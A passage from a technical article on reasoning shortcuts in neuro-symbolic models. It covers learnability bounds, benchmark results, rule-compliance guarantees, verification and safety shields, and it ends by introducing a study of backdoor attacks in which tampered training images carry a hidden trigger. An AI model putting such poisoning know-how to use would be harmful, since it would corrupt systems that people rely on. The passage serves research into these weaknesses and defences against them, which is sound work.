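label error ≥ Σ E(i→j)ᵏ, summing over all pairs of different values.

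With c possible values there are c(c − 1) kinds of mistake. For a given concept error, the sum is smallest when the mistakes are spread evenly over all of them, which gives

concept error ≤ [label error × (c(c − 1))ᵏ⁻¹]^(1/k).

Concept error is therefore at most a constant times label error to the power 1/k. With two images (k = 2) and a label error of 1%, the bound is 10% times the constant. The constant grows with the number of values a concept can take, so the bound is 14% for a concept with two values and 95% for ten digits. To guarantee a digit error of at most 1% with this bound, a developer would need a label error of about one in 900,000.

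The square root also appears in a simple example, so it isn't just an artefact of the proof. Suppose the rule is "at least one of the two bits is 1", every image shows a 1, and the model misreads a random 10% of the images. The label is wrong only when the model misreads both images, which happens 1% of the time, so the concept error rate (0.1) is the square root of the label error rate (0.01).

Label accuracy is a much better guide to concept accuracy for addition, because misreading exactly one digit always changes the sum. Wang and colleagues prove that for rules with this extra property, concept error shrinks in proportion to label error. Suppose two digits are drawn independently and the model misreads a share e of digits. It misreads exactly one of the two with probability 2e(1 − e), which makes the sum wrong. It misreads both with probability e², and the sum is then right only if the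 errors cancel, as when one digit is read 2 too high and the other 2 too low. At most half of these double errors can cancel, so the label error is at least 2e(1 − e) + e²/2. If the label error is 1%, the digit error is therefore at most about 0.5%.

Multiplication is unambiguous but lacks the extra property, since 0 × 1 = 0 × 2, so it gets only the weaker bound.

| Rule for two images, with a shared reader and independent draws | Upper bound on concept error at 1% label error |
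|---|---|
| Addition of two digits | about 0.5% |
| "At least one bit is 1" | 14% |
| Multiplication of two digits | 95% |
| XOR of two bits | 100% |

XOR has no useful bound at any label error, because of the reader that flips every bit.

### The images must come from independent draws

The tiny addition task with 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 seems to contradict this theorem. It has a shared reader and an unambiguous rule, yet 60 maps fit its labels.

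The explanation is that Wang and colleagues draw each example's images independently from a single distribution. If 4 can appear in one position, it can appear in both, so the data eventually include 4 + 4 = 8, which forces the reader to get 4 right. In the tiny task, a 4 always comes with a 5. If its images were drawn independently, with the four digits equally common, the earlier shortcut that misreads all four would get 75% of the sums wrong.

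Marconato and colleagues omit the independence condition when they restate the theorem in their survey. Without that condition, the survey's own two-sum example would be a counterexample.

In experiments on digit addition, Yang and colleagues selected training pairs by their sums, which makes the two digits in a pair dependent. On the third of their six sets, DeepProbLog got 94% of sums right but only 53% of digits. If the digits were drawn independently, a model that used the same reader for both digits would have to read about 97% of them correctly to get 94% of sums right.

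Even with independent draws, the theorem can require an enormous amount of data. The number of examples grows roughly as c²ᵏ⁻²/εᵏ, where ε is the concept error the developer will accept. For ten digits and an error of 1%, this factor is a million with two images and 10¹⁴ with four. For addition, it is only 1/ε, or 100.

### Learnability as a puzzle with one solution

He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, object that Wang and colleagues' condition relies on examples that may not be valid inputs, such as a row of nine 4s in Sudoku. They propose a test that treats the task as a puzzle in which each group of images with the same true concept needs a name, and each training example constrains the names. They prove that the task is learnable if and only if the puzzle has exactly one solution.

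The two conditions can give different results for the same rule. Suppose the label is whether the first of two digits is smaller than the second. Every pair of equal digits gets "no", so the rule is ambiguous. But if the data include every pair, a digit reader can get every label right only by keeping all ten digits in order, which requires reading each one correctly. Wang and colleagues want a guarantee for every distribution of images, including one in which every image shows a 3. In that case, a reader that takes every 3 for a 4 would never get a label wrong. He and Li exclude this case by assuming that every possible combination of concepts appears with at least some minimum probability κ.

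They also assume that the network already groups the images perfectly by concept, with a distinct output for each group, so it only has to learn which concept each group represents. Under this assumption, their formula gives a sample size of about 920 for learning digit addition with a concept error of at most 1%, if all 100 pairs are equally common. That is enough to make it likely that every pair appears, but it doesn't cover learning to tell the digits apart. He and Li suggest that self-supervised pre-training can produce such groups, and they leave less restricted networks as an open problem.

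When the puzzle has several solutions, He and Li count the concept values on which the solutions disagree, d, and divide by the total number of values, L. They show that the average concept error over the models that fit the labels is at most d/L, even with unlimited data. For example, if the label is the sum of two digits modulo 9, a model can swap 0 and 9 without changing the label. The solutions disagree on two of the ten digits, so the bound is 20%.

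The stop rule has the same form if a whole dashcam frame counts as one input with four possible concept vectors. The six solutions that keep the four vectors distinct differ on all three stopping combinations, so the bound is 75%. If the four kinds of scene are equally common, the average error over the six solutions is 50%.

The bound depends on an unstated assumption that the concept values are equally common. If 0s and 9s made up 60% of the images, swapping them would produce a concept error of 60%, three times the bound.

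### What a driving dataset breaks

BDD-OIA doesn't meet the conditions of any of these guarantees. Each input is a single frame with 21 concepts of different kinds, not separate images for a shared reader. Wang and colleagues also cover tasks where each concept has its own extractor and input, but they then require that changing any one concept always changes the label. The stop rule doesn't meet this requirement, because adding a pedestrian doesn't change the label when the light is already red.

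This failure could be dangerous. Suppose that 90% of scenes have a red light and 10% have a pedestrian, independently of each other. A model that recognises every red light but no pedestrians gets 1% of labels wrong, because it errs only when there is a pedestrian and no red light.

Concepts in a street scene are not independent either. For instance, a signal that is red can't also be green. Wang and colleagues leave dependent concepts to future work.

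The training data also can't meet He and Li's requirement that every possible combination appear. The driving rules, as Yang and colleagues list them, allow 262,144 combinations of the 21 concepts, and the roughly 16,000 training frames can cover at most 6% of them. The same rules don't allow a green light together with a pedestrian in the way, although a real street can easily have both. Some concepts are also much more common than others. Yang and colleagues count 7,805 annotations of a green light but only 163 of a person as an obstacle.

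Even if all the conditions held, the general bound would be of little use here, because with 21 yes-or-no concepts it falls below 100% only when the label error is less than about one in a million. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog got 69% of the action labels right and 58% of the concepts. Four versions of abductive learning got between 74% and 75% of the action labels right, while their concept accuracy ranged from 77% to 85%. The version with the highest concept accuracy had the lowest label accuracy of the four.

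## What trained models have been found to learn

When a task allows reasoning shortcuts, models trained in the ordinary way have usually learned one. In several experiments, models predicted more than 90% of labels correctly but almost no concepts. Most of the studies report F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct with the share of that class's true cases that the model finds. The scores below are averages over classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Unless stated otherwise, the models were trained with only labels and rules.

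### Complete data

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues trained models on two tasks: deciding whether the sum of three bits is odd, and adding two handwritten digits (about 42,000 training pairs). The training data for both tasks included every combination of concepts, and a single network predicted all the concepts together. For each architecture, they trained models from different random starting points until 30 fitted the labels almost perfectly, then measured how often these models had learned a shortcut.

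| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sum of two digits | 97% | 83% | 100% |

A shortage of data can't explain these figures. When the network instead processed each bit or digit separately, the share of shortcuts fell to zero for every architecture, as predicted by counting the maps that fit.

### Digits with missing combinations

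Processing each digit separately is no longer enough to prevent reasoning shortcuts when the training data omit some combinations of digits. On MNIST-EvenOdd, which never pairs an even digit with an odd one, all three architectures processed the digits separately. Their label scores were 85 for DeepProbLog, 99 for the semantic loss and 98 for logic tensor networks, but their digit scores were all below 1.

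In the runs with the best labels, DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks used only three of the ten digits. Only two of the 36 maps that fit this dataset use so few. One sends 0 and 5 to 2, sends 1, 2, 6 and 7 to 4, and sends 3, 4, 8 and 9 to 6. The other uses 3, 5 and 7. Both maps mislabel all ten digits but still get every training sum right. They would get every sum of an even and an odd digit wrong.

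Later runs gave similar results. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports digit accuracies of 8% for both DeepProbLog and the semantic loss and 13% for logic tensor networks, where guessing would give about 10%. A fourth design, which builds compliance with the rules into its output, reached 3%. On average, about seven of the ten digits never appeared in these models' predictions.

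A smaller dataset from Marconato and colleagues contains only the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. Two readings of the digits fit all three sums: the correct one, and one that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. Every architecture scored zero on the digits. DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks didn't even fit the labels. Their label scores of 68 and 67 are about what a model gets with two of the three sums right, so the correct digits would have fit the labels better than the ones they learned.

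When the labels were products instead, label scores rose to between 98 and 100, and digit scores to between 38 and 78. The semantic loss and logic tensor networks never recognised the 2, because it appears only in 0 × 2 = 0, where any other digit would give the same product.

A low concept score can have causes other than a shortcut. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) trained models on four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A model must read 0 and 1 correctly to get these sums right, but it can read 2 as 3 if it also reads 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. Every shortcut misreads all of the 2s, 3s and 4s. Zeros and ones make up 41% of the test images, so a model with a shortcut should score about 41% on digits. NeurASP, which connects a network to a logic solver, averaged 41.1% over ten runs, so it apparently learned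 a shortcut every time.

Logic tensor networks and the semantic loss scored 19.1%, the same as a model that reads every image as 0, and DeepProbLog scored 0.2%. These models probably failed to fit the labels, perhaps because training lasted only five passes through the data. Takemura and Inoue attribute these results to shortcuts as well, but a shared digit reader that gets all four sums right can't score below 41%. The results after adding the sum 0 + 2 also suggest a failure to fit the labels. With that sum, only the correct map fits, and NeurASP rose to 97%, but DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks didn't improve.

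In another of their experiments, models could satisfy a rule without learning the concept it was meant to teach. The training data had labels for every digit except 6, plus a rule that an image shows a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. DeepProbLog, NeurASP and the semantic loss recognised none of the sixes in the test set. In 94% to 100% of cases, they did not classify an upside-down six as a 9, so the rule almost never applied. DeepStochLog, a relative of DeepProbLog based on probabilistic grammars, recognised 98% of the sixes, so the task was learnable.

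### Shapes and traffic scenes

The widest set of baselines comes from Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. The suite, called rsbench, has eight tasks:

- Three arithmetic tasks use handwritten digits: MNIST-EvenOdd, a version with only the digits 0 to 4, and systems of equations.
- MNLogic asks whether a row of handwritten zeros and ones satisfies a random logical formula.
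- Kand-Logic shows several pictures of coloured shapes and asks whether they all follow the same pattern, such as each having exactly two shapes of one colour.
- CLE4EVR asks whether a rendered 3D scene contains two objects that match in colour and shape.
- BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA are driving tasks. SDD-OIA has the same actions, concepts and rules as BDD-OIA, but its street scenes are computer-generated.

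Bortolotti and colleagues tested five architectures on three of the tasks, with ten runs each. Two were DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks. The third was a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts but learns its own simple layer to map them to labels. It needs some annotated concepts, so the researchers supplied between 20 and about 700 examples, depending on the task. The other two were a plain neural network and a network built on CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and captions. Neither predicts concepts explicitly, so the researchers estimated the concepts from the networks' internal activity, which adds noise.

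| F1 score | EvenOdd labels | EvenOdd concepts | Kand-Logic labels | Kand-Logic concepts | SDD-OIA labels | SDD-OIA concepts | SDD-OIA labels, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 94 | 6 | 87 | 25 | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic tensor networks | 66 | 5 | 77 | 35 | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck (some annotated concepts) | 89 | 44 | 36 | 59 | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Plain network | 57 | 7 | 72 | 33 | 93 | 44 | 47 |
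| CLIP-based network | 62 | 4 | 99 | 32 | 90 | 43 | 81 |

Kand-Logic has three colours and three shapes, so random guessing would give a concept score of about 33. DeepProbLog's concept score was lower than that, even though its label score was 87. The concept bottleneck model had the best concept scores on all three tasks but poor label scores on Kand-Logic and SDD-OIA. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the poor label scores to a final layer too simple for the rules.

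For the last column, the researchers tested the trained models under the ambulance rules described earlier, with the same concepts. An extractor with correct concepts would need no retraining for this test. DeepProbLog fell by 18 points and logic tensor networks by 10. The plain network fell by 46 points and the CLIP-based one by 9, but neither contains written rules to replace, so their losses are weak evidence about their concepts.

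For real photographs, the evidence comes from BDD-OIA. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on its action labels and got scores of 71 for actions and 39 for concepts. To find out how learnable the concepts were, they also trained an extractor on the annotated concepts alone and then applied the rules to its output. This model scored 60 on concepts but only 65 on actions. A developer who chose between the two by their action scores would have picked the one with the worse concepts. (The mismatched left-turn annotations described earlier may account for part of the difference in action scores.)

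They also compared the true combinations of concepts in the training images with the predicted ones. For some actions, DeepProbLog predicted the same combination for every scene, whatever the actual reason for the action. This is closer to the map that uses one name for both pedestrians and red lights than to the one that swaps their names. The comparison covers whole combinations, so it doesn't show how often the model mistook a pedestrian for a red light.

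The size of the problem on BDD-OIA is hard to determine. Andolfi and Giunchiglia report a concept score of only 8 for DeepProbLog, with large variation between runs, while Yang and colleagues' figure of 58% was for accuracy. The studies may also differ in their networks and in how they average over the 21 concepts, some of which are rare.

### Tasks that arrive one after another

Shortcuts cause further problems when a model must reuse concepts from one task in the next. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato and colleagues trained models on sequences of tasks without keeping all the old data. Neural networks tend to lose earlier skills under these conditions, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A common countermeasure is replay, in which the developer stores a small sample of old examples and mixes them into later training.

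Their first sequence has nine digit-addition tasks and no shortcuts. The first task covers sums of 0 and 1, the next covers sums of 2 and 3, and so on. A DeepProbLog model trained on all the tasks at once got about 96% of sums and 99% of digits right, without any digit labels. When it was trained on one task after another, it got 7% of sums right by the end. Replaying stored examples together with the old model's outputs raised its accuracy to 68% on sums and 81% on digits. With the same replay, a concept bottleneck model got only 19% of sums right, even though 10% of its examples had annotated digits. It had to learn addition and forgot much of what it had learned, which DeepProbLog avoids because its addition rule is fixed.

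The other two sequences do allow shortcuts. In the digit version, the model first learns the four even sums of MNIST-EvenOdd and then all sums of two odd digits. An extra test set contains pairs that never occur in training, such as 0 and 1. The object version is based on CLE4EVR. Each image shows two objects, and the model must predict whether they match in colour, shape, both or neither. Each of the five tasks introduces two new colours and two new shapes, and the extra test set combines objects from different tasks.

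With replay and no annotated concepts, DeepProbLog got 78% of the object labels right but only 8% of the concepts, slightly worse than guessing among ten values. On unseen combinations, it labeled 28% correctly. In the digit version, it got 41% of labels, 20% of digits and 8% of unseen sums right.

Marconato and colleagues' remedy, called COOL, has two parts. Annotators mark the concepts in a few examples from each task, and the model trains on these annotations directly. The second part is concept rehearsal. For each stored example, the developer also saves the concept probabilities that the old model predicted, and later training adds the penalty

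α · KL(p_new(c | x) ‖ p_old(c | x)) − β · log p_new(y | x; K).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the new and old concept probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The other term keeps the old labels correct under the old task's rules, and α and β set the weights. Marconato and colleagues prove that if the old model did well on past tasks and the new model's concepts stay close to the old ones, the new model also does well on them. This holds even if the rules change from task to task.

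Rehearsal is useful only if the stored concepts are right, as a comparison with ordinary replay shows.

| Accuracy of DeepProbLog (%) | Digit labels | Digit concepts | Unseen digit pairs | Object labels | Object concepts | Unseen object pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, no annotated concepts | 41 | 20 | 8 | 78 | 8 | 28 |
| COOL, no annotated concepts | 39 | 24 | 5 | 71 | 9 | 26 |
| Replay, 1% annotated | 76 | 49 | 7 | 73 | 19 | 25 |
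| COOL, 1% annotated | 68 | 78 | 53 | 83 | 86 | 91 |

Annotating 1% of the examples means about 30 per digit task and 12 per object task. Annotations alone did little for replay, because the model learned good concepts in one task and lost them in the next. With 10% annotated, another replay method labeled digits most accurately, at 82%, but got only 5% of unseen pairs right. COOL labeled 71% of digits correctly and got 57% of unseen pairs right.

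### How representative the tasks are

These experiments don't establish how common shortcuts are in practice. Bortolotti and colleagues chose tasks for rsbench that provably admit shortcuts, and the even-odd datasets omit some combinations on purpose. Most of the inputs are handwritten digits or computer-generated scenes, and BDD-OIA is the only dataset here with photographs of real streets. None of the studies examines a deployed system.

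Ordinary mistakes can also lower concept scores, as shortcuts do. These mistakes have little effect on clean digits, because a network can learn to read nearly all of them. On BDD-OIA, even the extractor trained directly on annotations scored only 60, so shortcuts can explain at most part of the gap between DeepProbLog's score and 100.

### Does training favour the intended concepts?

Networks learn some functions much more easily than others. If the intended concepts are among the easy ones, ordinary training might find them even when many shortcuts exist. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues argue that nothing in training favours one map over another when both give the same labels. That is true of the training loss, but a network may still learn one of those maps more easily than the other.

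These preferences sometimes help models avoid shortcuts. In full digit addition, roughly 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps fit the data when a network sees both digits at once. If training picked one at random, it would almost certainly not find the intended map. Yet one in 30 DeepProbLog models avoided shortcuts, as did about one in six models trained with the semantic loss.

In other cases, the preferences work against the intended concepts. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the best runs of two architectures learned the rare maps that use only three digits. In the continual-learning experiments, models often read 4 as 9 because the two look alike. The even sums then force the rest of the shortcut described earlier, which reads every even digit as an odd one. If all unseen pairs were equally common, a model that used this shortcut and read the odd digits correctly would get about 6% of them right. This is close to the 5%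 to 8% that replay methods achieved with some annotated digits.

A network can use visual similarity to group all the sevens together, but it can't learn from similarity alone that the group's name is 7. In the coin experiment described earlier, successful runs reached the intended solution no more often than expected by chance.

Pre-training on other images was not enough for DeepProbLog to learn the BDD-OIA concepts well. The models used features from an object detector pre-trained on ordinary photographs and then tuned on driving scenes, but DeepProbLog scored only 39 on concepts, against 60 for the extractor that learned from annotations using the same features.

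## What a guarantee of rule compliance covers

Developers often choose a neuro-symbolic predictor because its outputs are certain to obey the rules, which can mean two things. Symbol-level compliance, which the literature calls validity, means that the label agrees with the concepts the model predicts, so whenever it predicts "red light", it also predicts "stop". World-level compliance, which traffic law requires, means that the label matches the actual road conditions, so the car stops whenever there is a red light.

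Symbol-level compliance means that the predicted concepts c and the label y together satisfy the rules K, and world-level compliance means that the true concepts g and the label y do. An inference layer receives c but never g, so it can pick a label that fits c for any image but can't compare that label with g. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues state that shortcuts have no impact on validity, which is correct at the symbol level. This symbol-level guarantee doesn't depend on what the image shows. It would hold even for television static, because the model would still predict some concepts and derive a label from them.

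World-level compliance also holds if either the predicted concepts that the rules use are correct or the label is correct, because the correct label is one that the rules allow for the scene. The car that swaps "pedestrian" and "red light" still gets the label right under the ordinary stop rule, so it complies exactly as well as a car with correct concepts for as long as that rule stays the same.

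### The ambulance, scene by scene

The ambulance described earlier, from a 2023 example by Marconato and colleagues, keeps the extractor with the swapped names but follows a new rule in emergencies. Simplified, that rule is "stop if and only if there is a pedestrian".

| True scene | Predicted concepts | Action in an emergency | Fits the predicted concepts? | Fits the scene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
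| Neither | Neither | go | yes | yes |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | go | yes | no, it should stop |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | stop | yes | no, it should go |
| Both | Both | stop | yes | yes |

In the second row, the ambulance is driving at a pedestrian, but the vehicle's log records an emergency, a red light, no pedestrian and the decision to go. The rule prescribes that decision for the recorded conditions, so anyone who audits the log will find nothing wrong.

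The swap is only one of the 27 concept maps that fit the ordinary labels perfectly. Of these, 15 would send the ambulance through at least one kind of scene with a pedestrian in it. Another 8 would only make it stop needlessly at red lights. The remaining 4, including the intended map, choose the right action under both rules. Label accuracy on the original task can't tell these groups apart. (The rule-change tests described earlier measured losses of this sort.)

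Even if the rules stay the same, a new combination of concepts can make the two kinds of compliance diverge. As described earlier, a car trained without any scene that had both a pedestrian and a red light may mistake its first such scene for an empty road. It would then drive on, and doing so would be consistent with its own concepts and the rule it was trained on.

Ordinary perception errors have the same effect. If an extractor with the right names misses a pedestrian in fog, the resulting "go" is also compliant at the symbol level. But a developer can find these errors by testing on foggy scenes and counting wrong actions. A shortcut produces no wrong actions on familiar scenes under the old rule, so testing more of those scenes won't reveal it.

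### When correct labels are enough

Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts do no harm where only correct labels matter. When the rules are correct, a model can break them in the world only by giving a wrong label, so the share of scenes in which it breaks them can't exceed its label error rate. If a car picks the wrong action in 0.1% of representative test scenes, it violates the rules in at most 0.1% of them. We can calculate this bound without knowing what the model's concepts mean.

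The true share may be lower still, because many rules run in one direction. One common version of the stop rule requires stopping for a pedestrian or a red light but doesn't require going when the road is clear. Under that version a needless stop is a wrong label but not a violation. (It also means that a car that never moves is perfectly compliant, so compliance alone is not much of a goal.)

A shortcut does no harm in a machine that only has to output the sum of the digits on one kind of form, so the developer would gain nothing by paying annotators to remove it.

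The bound comes from the test set, however, not from the inference layer. A plain network with the same label error would get the same assurance about the street. The rules may have helped the predictor reach that error with less data, but they add no further protection. The bound is also an average, so a label error of 1% can consist entirely of failures to stop for people, as with the earlier model that recognised no pedestrians. The bound applies only while the scenes and rules in use resemble those in the test.

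### Layers that enforce rules and penalties that encourage them

Not every architecture guarantees even symbol-level compliance. The difference lies in whether the model still uses the rules after training.

| Method | Role of the rules on a new image | What is certain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | They determine each label's probability | A label gets probability only from concept vectors that allow it |
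| Abductive learning | They turn predicted concepts into a label | The model never outputs a label that the rules exclude |
| Logic tensor networks | They select the label that best fits the most probable concepts | Compliance, unless those concepts already break a rule |
| CCN+, PiShield | A layer enforces them on the output | Every output satisfies the constraints |
| Semantic loss | None | Nothing |

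DeepProbLog's guarantee applies to the whole distribution over concepts, so the model's output can seem to contradict the most likely concept values. Suppose the extractor gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.4 and "red light" 0.4. The most probable combination is then "neither", at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, but the three combinations that require stopping add up to 0.64, so the model outputs "stop". A display that rounded each concept to yes or no would show no pedestrian and no red light, even though the car had stopped. The model has still followed the rule, and stopping is sensible when there is a 64% chance that something requires it.

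With logic tensor networks, the most probable concept vector may itself break a rule. If it contains both a red and a green light, and the rules forbid the combination, no label can make it comply. Marconato and colleagues mention this exception in one part of their survey but elsewhere list logic tensor networks among the methods whose output always complies. They suggest CCN+, a layer based on fuzzy logic, as a way to prevent such violations. Takemura and colleagues similarly describe PiShield as a set of layers that guarantee the constraints are met regardless of the input.

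A network trained with the semantic loss doesn't use the rules after training, so it can predict "pedestrian" together with "go" on a new image. Even if its penalty fell to exactly zero in training, it might break the rules on test images or unfamiliar scenes. In exchange, the model is fast and light, since it needs only a single pass through the network and the developer can discard the compiled rules after training. It is also harder to adapt to new rules, because its weights encode the old ones. With a DeepProbLog model, the developer can replace the stop rule with the ambulance rule in an afternoon.

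That ease of editing makes the ambulance dangerous. A hard layer always derives "go" from "emergency, red light, no pedestrian".

### Rules about outputs and rules about the scene

If K mentions only labels, neither c nor g appears in it, so a label that satisfies K at the symbol level also satisfies it in the world.

A class hierarchy rule such as "every dog is an animal" constrains two tags that a photo tagger outputs. A layer that adds "animal" whenever the tagger outputs "dog" enforces the rule completely, whatever the network responded to in the photo. The tagger can still mislabel a parked car as a dog, and the layer will then add "animal". The layer guarantees that the tags are consistent with each other, which anyone can check without seeing the photo. This consistency is often enough for a database or another program that takes the tags as input.

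Output-only rules are also safer because, unlike latent concepts, outputs have meanings fixed by the labels developers train on or by what the outputs control. For example, "dog" gets its meaning from thousands of photos that people tagged "dog", and "stop" gets its meaning from the brakes it controls.

A single rulebook can contain both kinds of rule. The rules for SDD-OIA, the computer-generated driving task, forbid giving the commands "move forward" and "stop" together, and they also require a stop for certain things in the road. A hard layer can guarantee that the car will never receive the contradictory command, but it can guarantee a stop for a pedestrian only if the extractor predicts one. When a developer advertises guaranteed compliance, it is worth checking which rules mention something the model has to perceive.

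### Proofs about stop signs

The same condition applies when engineers use a learned concept outside the model that learned it. Formal verification is a good example because a mathematical proof seems like the strongest assurance available.

Verification tools try to prove that a network has some property on every input, not only on test images. The property has to be a formula about the network's inputs and outputs. "Small changes to the image don't change the answer" can be written that way, but "the car brakes for stop signs" can't, since nobody can define a stop sign in pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to let a second network supply the definition. If f is the driving network and g is a network trained to detect stop signs, the property becomes:

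if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate", for every image x.

To check the property, the verifier assigns a variable to every neuron in both networks and writes an equation relating its value to those of the neurons feeding into it. It then uses a constraint solver to search for an image on which g outputs "yes" and f outputs something other than "decelerate". If the solver shows that no such image exists, this proves the property. If it finds one, the engineer has a counterexample to study.

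Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 checks of this type on small networks for handwritten digits and German traffic signs. One property was that the classifier outputs a given class whenever a detector for that class fires. The verifier proved this for all the traffic-sign networks, whose images had been shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. It found counterexamples for the digit networks, except in one check that ran out of time.

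The solver proves a relation between two networks, and this relation applies to actual stop signs only if g outputs "yes" for them. If g misses a kind of sign, the proof doesn't cover how f treats it, and if g never outputs "yes", the property is true of any f. Xie and colleagues call adequate specification networks "an essential requirement". They advise engineers to train g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks.

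Their own detectors learned from annotated classes, so reasoning shortcuts were not a risk. They become a risk when an engineer takes g from a predictor that learned its concepts from labels and rules. If that predictor's "pedestrian" output responds to red lights, a proof that the car brakes for pedestrians actually establishes that it brakes at red lights. The advice to use different data is not enough to prevent this, because shortcuts come from the rules. A second extractor trained on new images with the same stop rule can confuse the two in the same way.

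Using a predictor's own extractor as g would be worse. The inference layer already derives "stop" from "pedestrian", so the property holds by construction. Proving it would take considerable effort and confirm only that the predictor follows the rule at the level of its symbols.

Probabilistic verification has the same problem. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (2024) reduces many verification tasks to calculating the total probability of all the cases that satisfy a formula, which can include both numerical and yes-or-no variables. The method can handle probabilistic models and properties such as fairness across a population, though it remains difficult to scale to large systems. An engineer could use it to calculate the probability that a car stops when there is a pedestrian. If a learned concept defines "pedestrian", the result is the probability that the car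 stops in scenes that activate that concept. If the model has swapped its concepts for pedestrians and red lights, those are scenes with red lights.

### Shields that rely on perceived facts

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Its policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in state s. Since trial and error can be dangerous, developers sometimes add a shield, a component that steers the agent away from unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) builds one from a logic program. The program contains probabilistic facts about the current state, such as an obstacle in front with probability 0.8, and rules about which actions lead to a crash. From these it computes the probability that each action is safe and reweights the policy:

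π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / P(safe | s),

where P(safe | s) is the average safety of the original policy.

Suppose that, without the shield, the agent is equally likely to accelerate or brake, and that accelerating causes a crash exactly when there is an obstacle. If the probability of an obstacle is 0.8, accelerating is safe with probability 0.2 and braking with probability 1, so the average probability of safety is 0.6. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating from 50% to 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.6, or about 17%.

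Now suppose a neural network supplies the fact and gives the obstacle a probability of only 0.1 because it assigns pedestrians to another concept. Accelerating then counts as 90% safe, and the shield lowers the probability of accelerating only to 47%. If somebody is standing in front of the car, the risk of a collision is almost three times what it was when the network detected the obstacle. Yet the shield's estimate of the shielded policy's safety rises from 87% to 95%.

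*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), a later paper in the same line of work, describes the number as the probability of safety "according to the encoded specification" and a description of the state, whose basic facts a neural network may provide. The 95% is accurate in that sense. Whether it also holds on the road depends on how the network learned its facts. A detector trained on annotated obstacles will make ordinary mistakes, which a developer can measure, but a concept taken from a predictor trained only on labels may mean something different from what the specification assumes.

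### Reward machines and swapped names

Some tasks depend on what the agent has already done, for example "visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door, in any order". A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks progress on such a task. It changes state whenever the agent reaches a relevant item, and its state determines the reward. Ordinary reward machines need someone to specify which observations count as "door" or "lava". *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) removes that requirement. The agent is given the automaton but not told what any of the items look like, and it trains a network to recognise them from sequences of observations and rewards.

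In a grid world inspired by Minecraft, the agents earned nearly as much reward as agents that had the correct grounding from the start. They did much better than agents with a recurrent network and no knowledge of the task.

The task above also has shortcuts, and we can count them. The reward depends only on how many of the three required items the agent has visited, so the network can assign their names in any of 3! = 6 ways. The grid also contains a gem and empty cells, which don't affect the task, so the network can label each of these two as either "gem" or "empty", in 2² = 4 ways. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 maps that predict every reward correctly, whatever the agent does, and 23 of them are wrong. Umili and colleagues call such shortcuts unremovable, because no further experience with the same task can rule them out.

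Across their tasks, Umili and colleagues found an average of about 27 maps that fit when the agent only had to visit items, and 6 when it also had to avoid some, counting the correct map in both cases. Five symbols allow 3,125 possible maps, and they consider these numbers relatively low. Marconato and colleagues, including Umili, write in a later survey that the same analysis found an extremely high number of shortcuts, but the original figures don't support that description.

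Within a single task, the swaps are harmless. An agent that has exchanged "door" and "lava" still visits both, tells them apart, and collects the full reward. The problem appears when the task changes, as it did in the ambulance example when the rule changed. If the developer gives the agent a new task, "reach the door and never touch the lava", and relies on the concepts it has already learned, the agent will walk into the lava and avoid the door, while its reward machine registers the task as complete.

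How much this matters in practice depends on how the agent was trained. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, trained one recognition network on a fixed set of 10,000 tasks written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that unfold over time. A map that swaps "door" and "lava" fits a task that requires both, but not a task that requires one and forbids the other. With that many tasks, few wrong maps are likely to fit them all.

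The concepts did transfer. In the harder of two simulated environments, the network recognised symbols with more than 95% accuracy. On unseen, more complex tasks, the agents did almost as well as agents with the true grounding. On a scale from −1 for failure to 1 for success, the largest gap on tasks that the agents could learn was 0.93 against 0.98. (In that environment, even agents with the true grounding did not learn the tasks that involved avoiding something.) The symbols were simple, since each one meant only that the agent was standing on a certain item or coloured zone. Still, the result shows that concepts learned without annotation can sometimes be reused. Reuse is riskiest when the concepts come from one task with one set of rules.

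### What rules do against poisoned training data

The wrong concepts discussed so far arose by accident, but someone could also cause them on purpose by tampering with training examples so that a hidden mark in an image makes the trained model give a wrong output. People have often assumed that neuro-symbolic models resist such attacks because they must obey their rules. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* by comparing DeepProbLog with plain networks on four tasks. Both used the same visual encoder, so any difference came from the rules.

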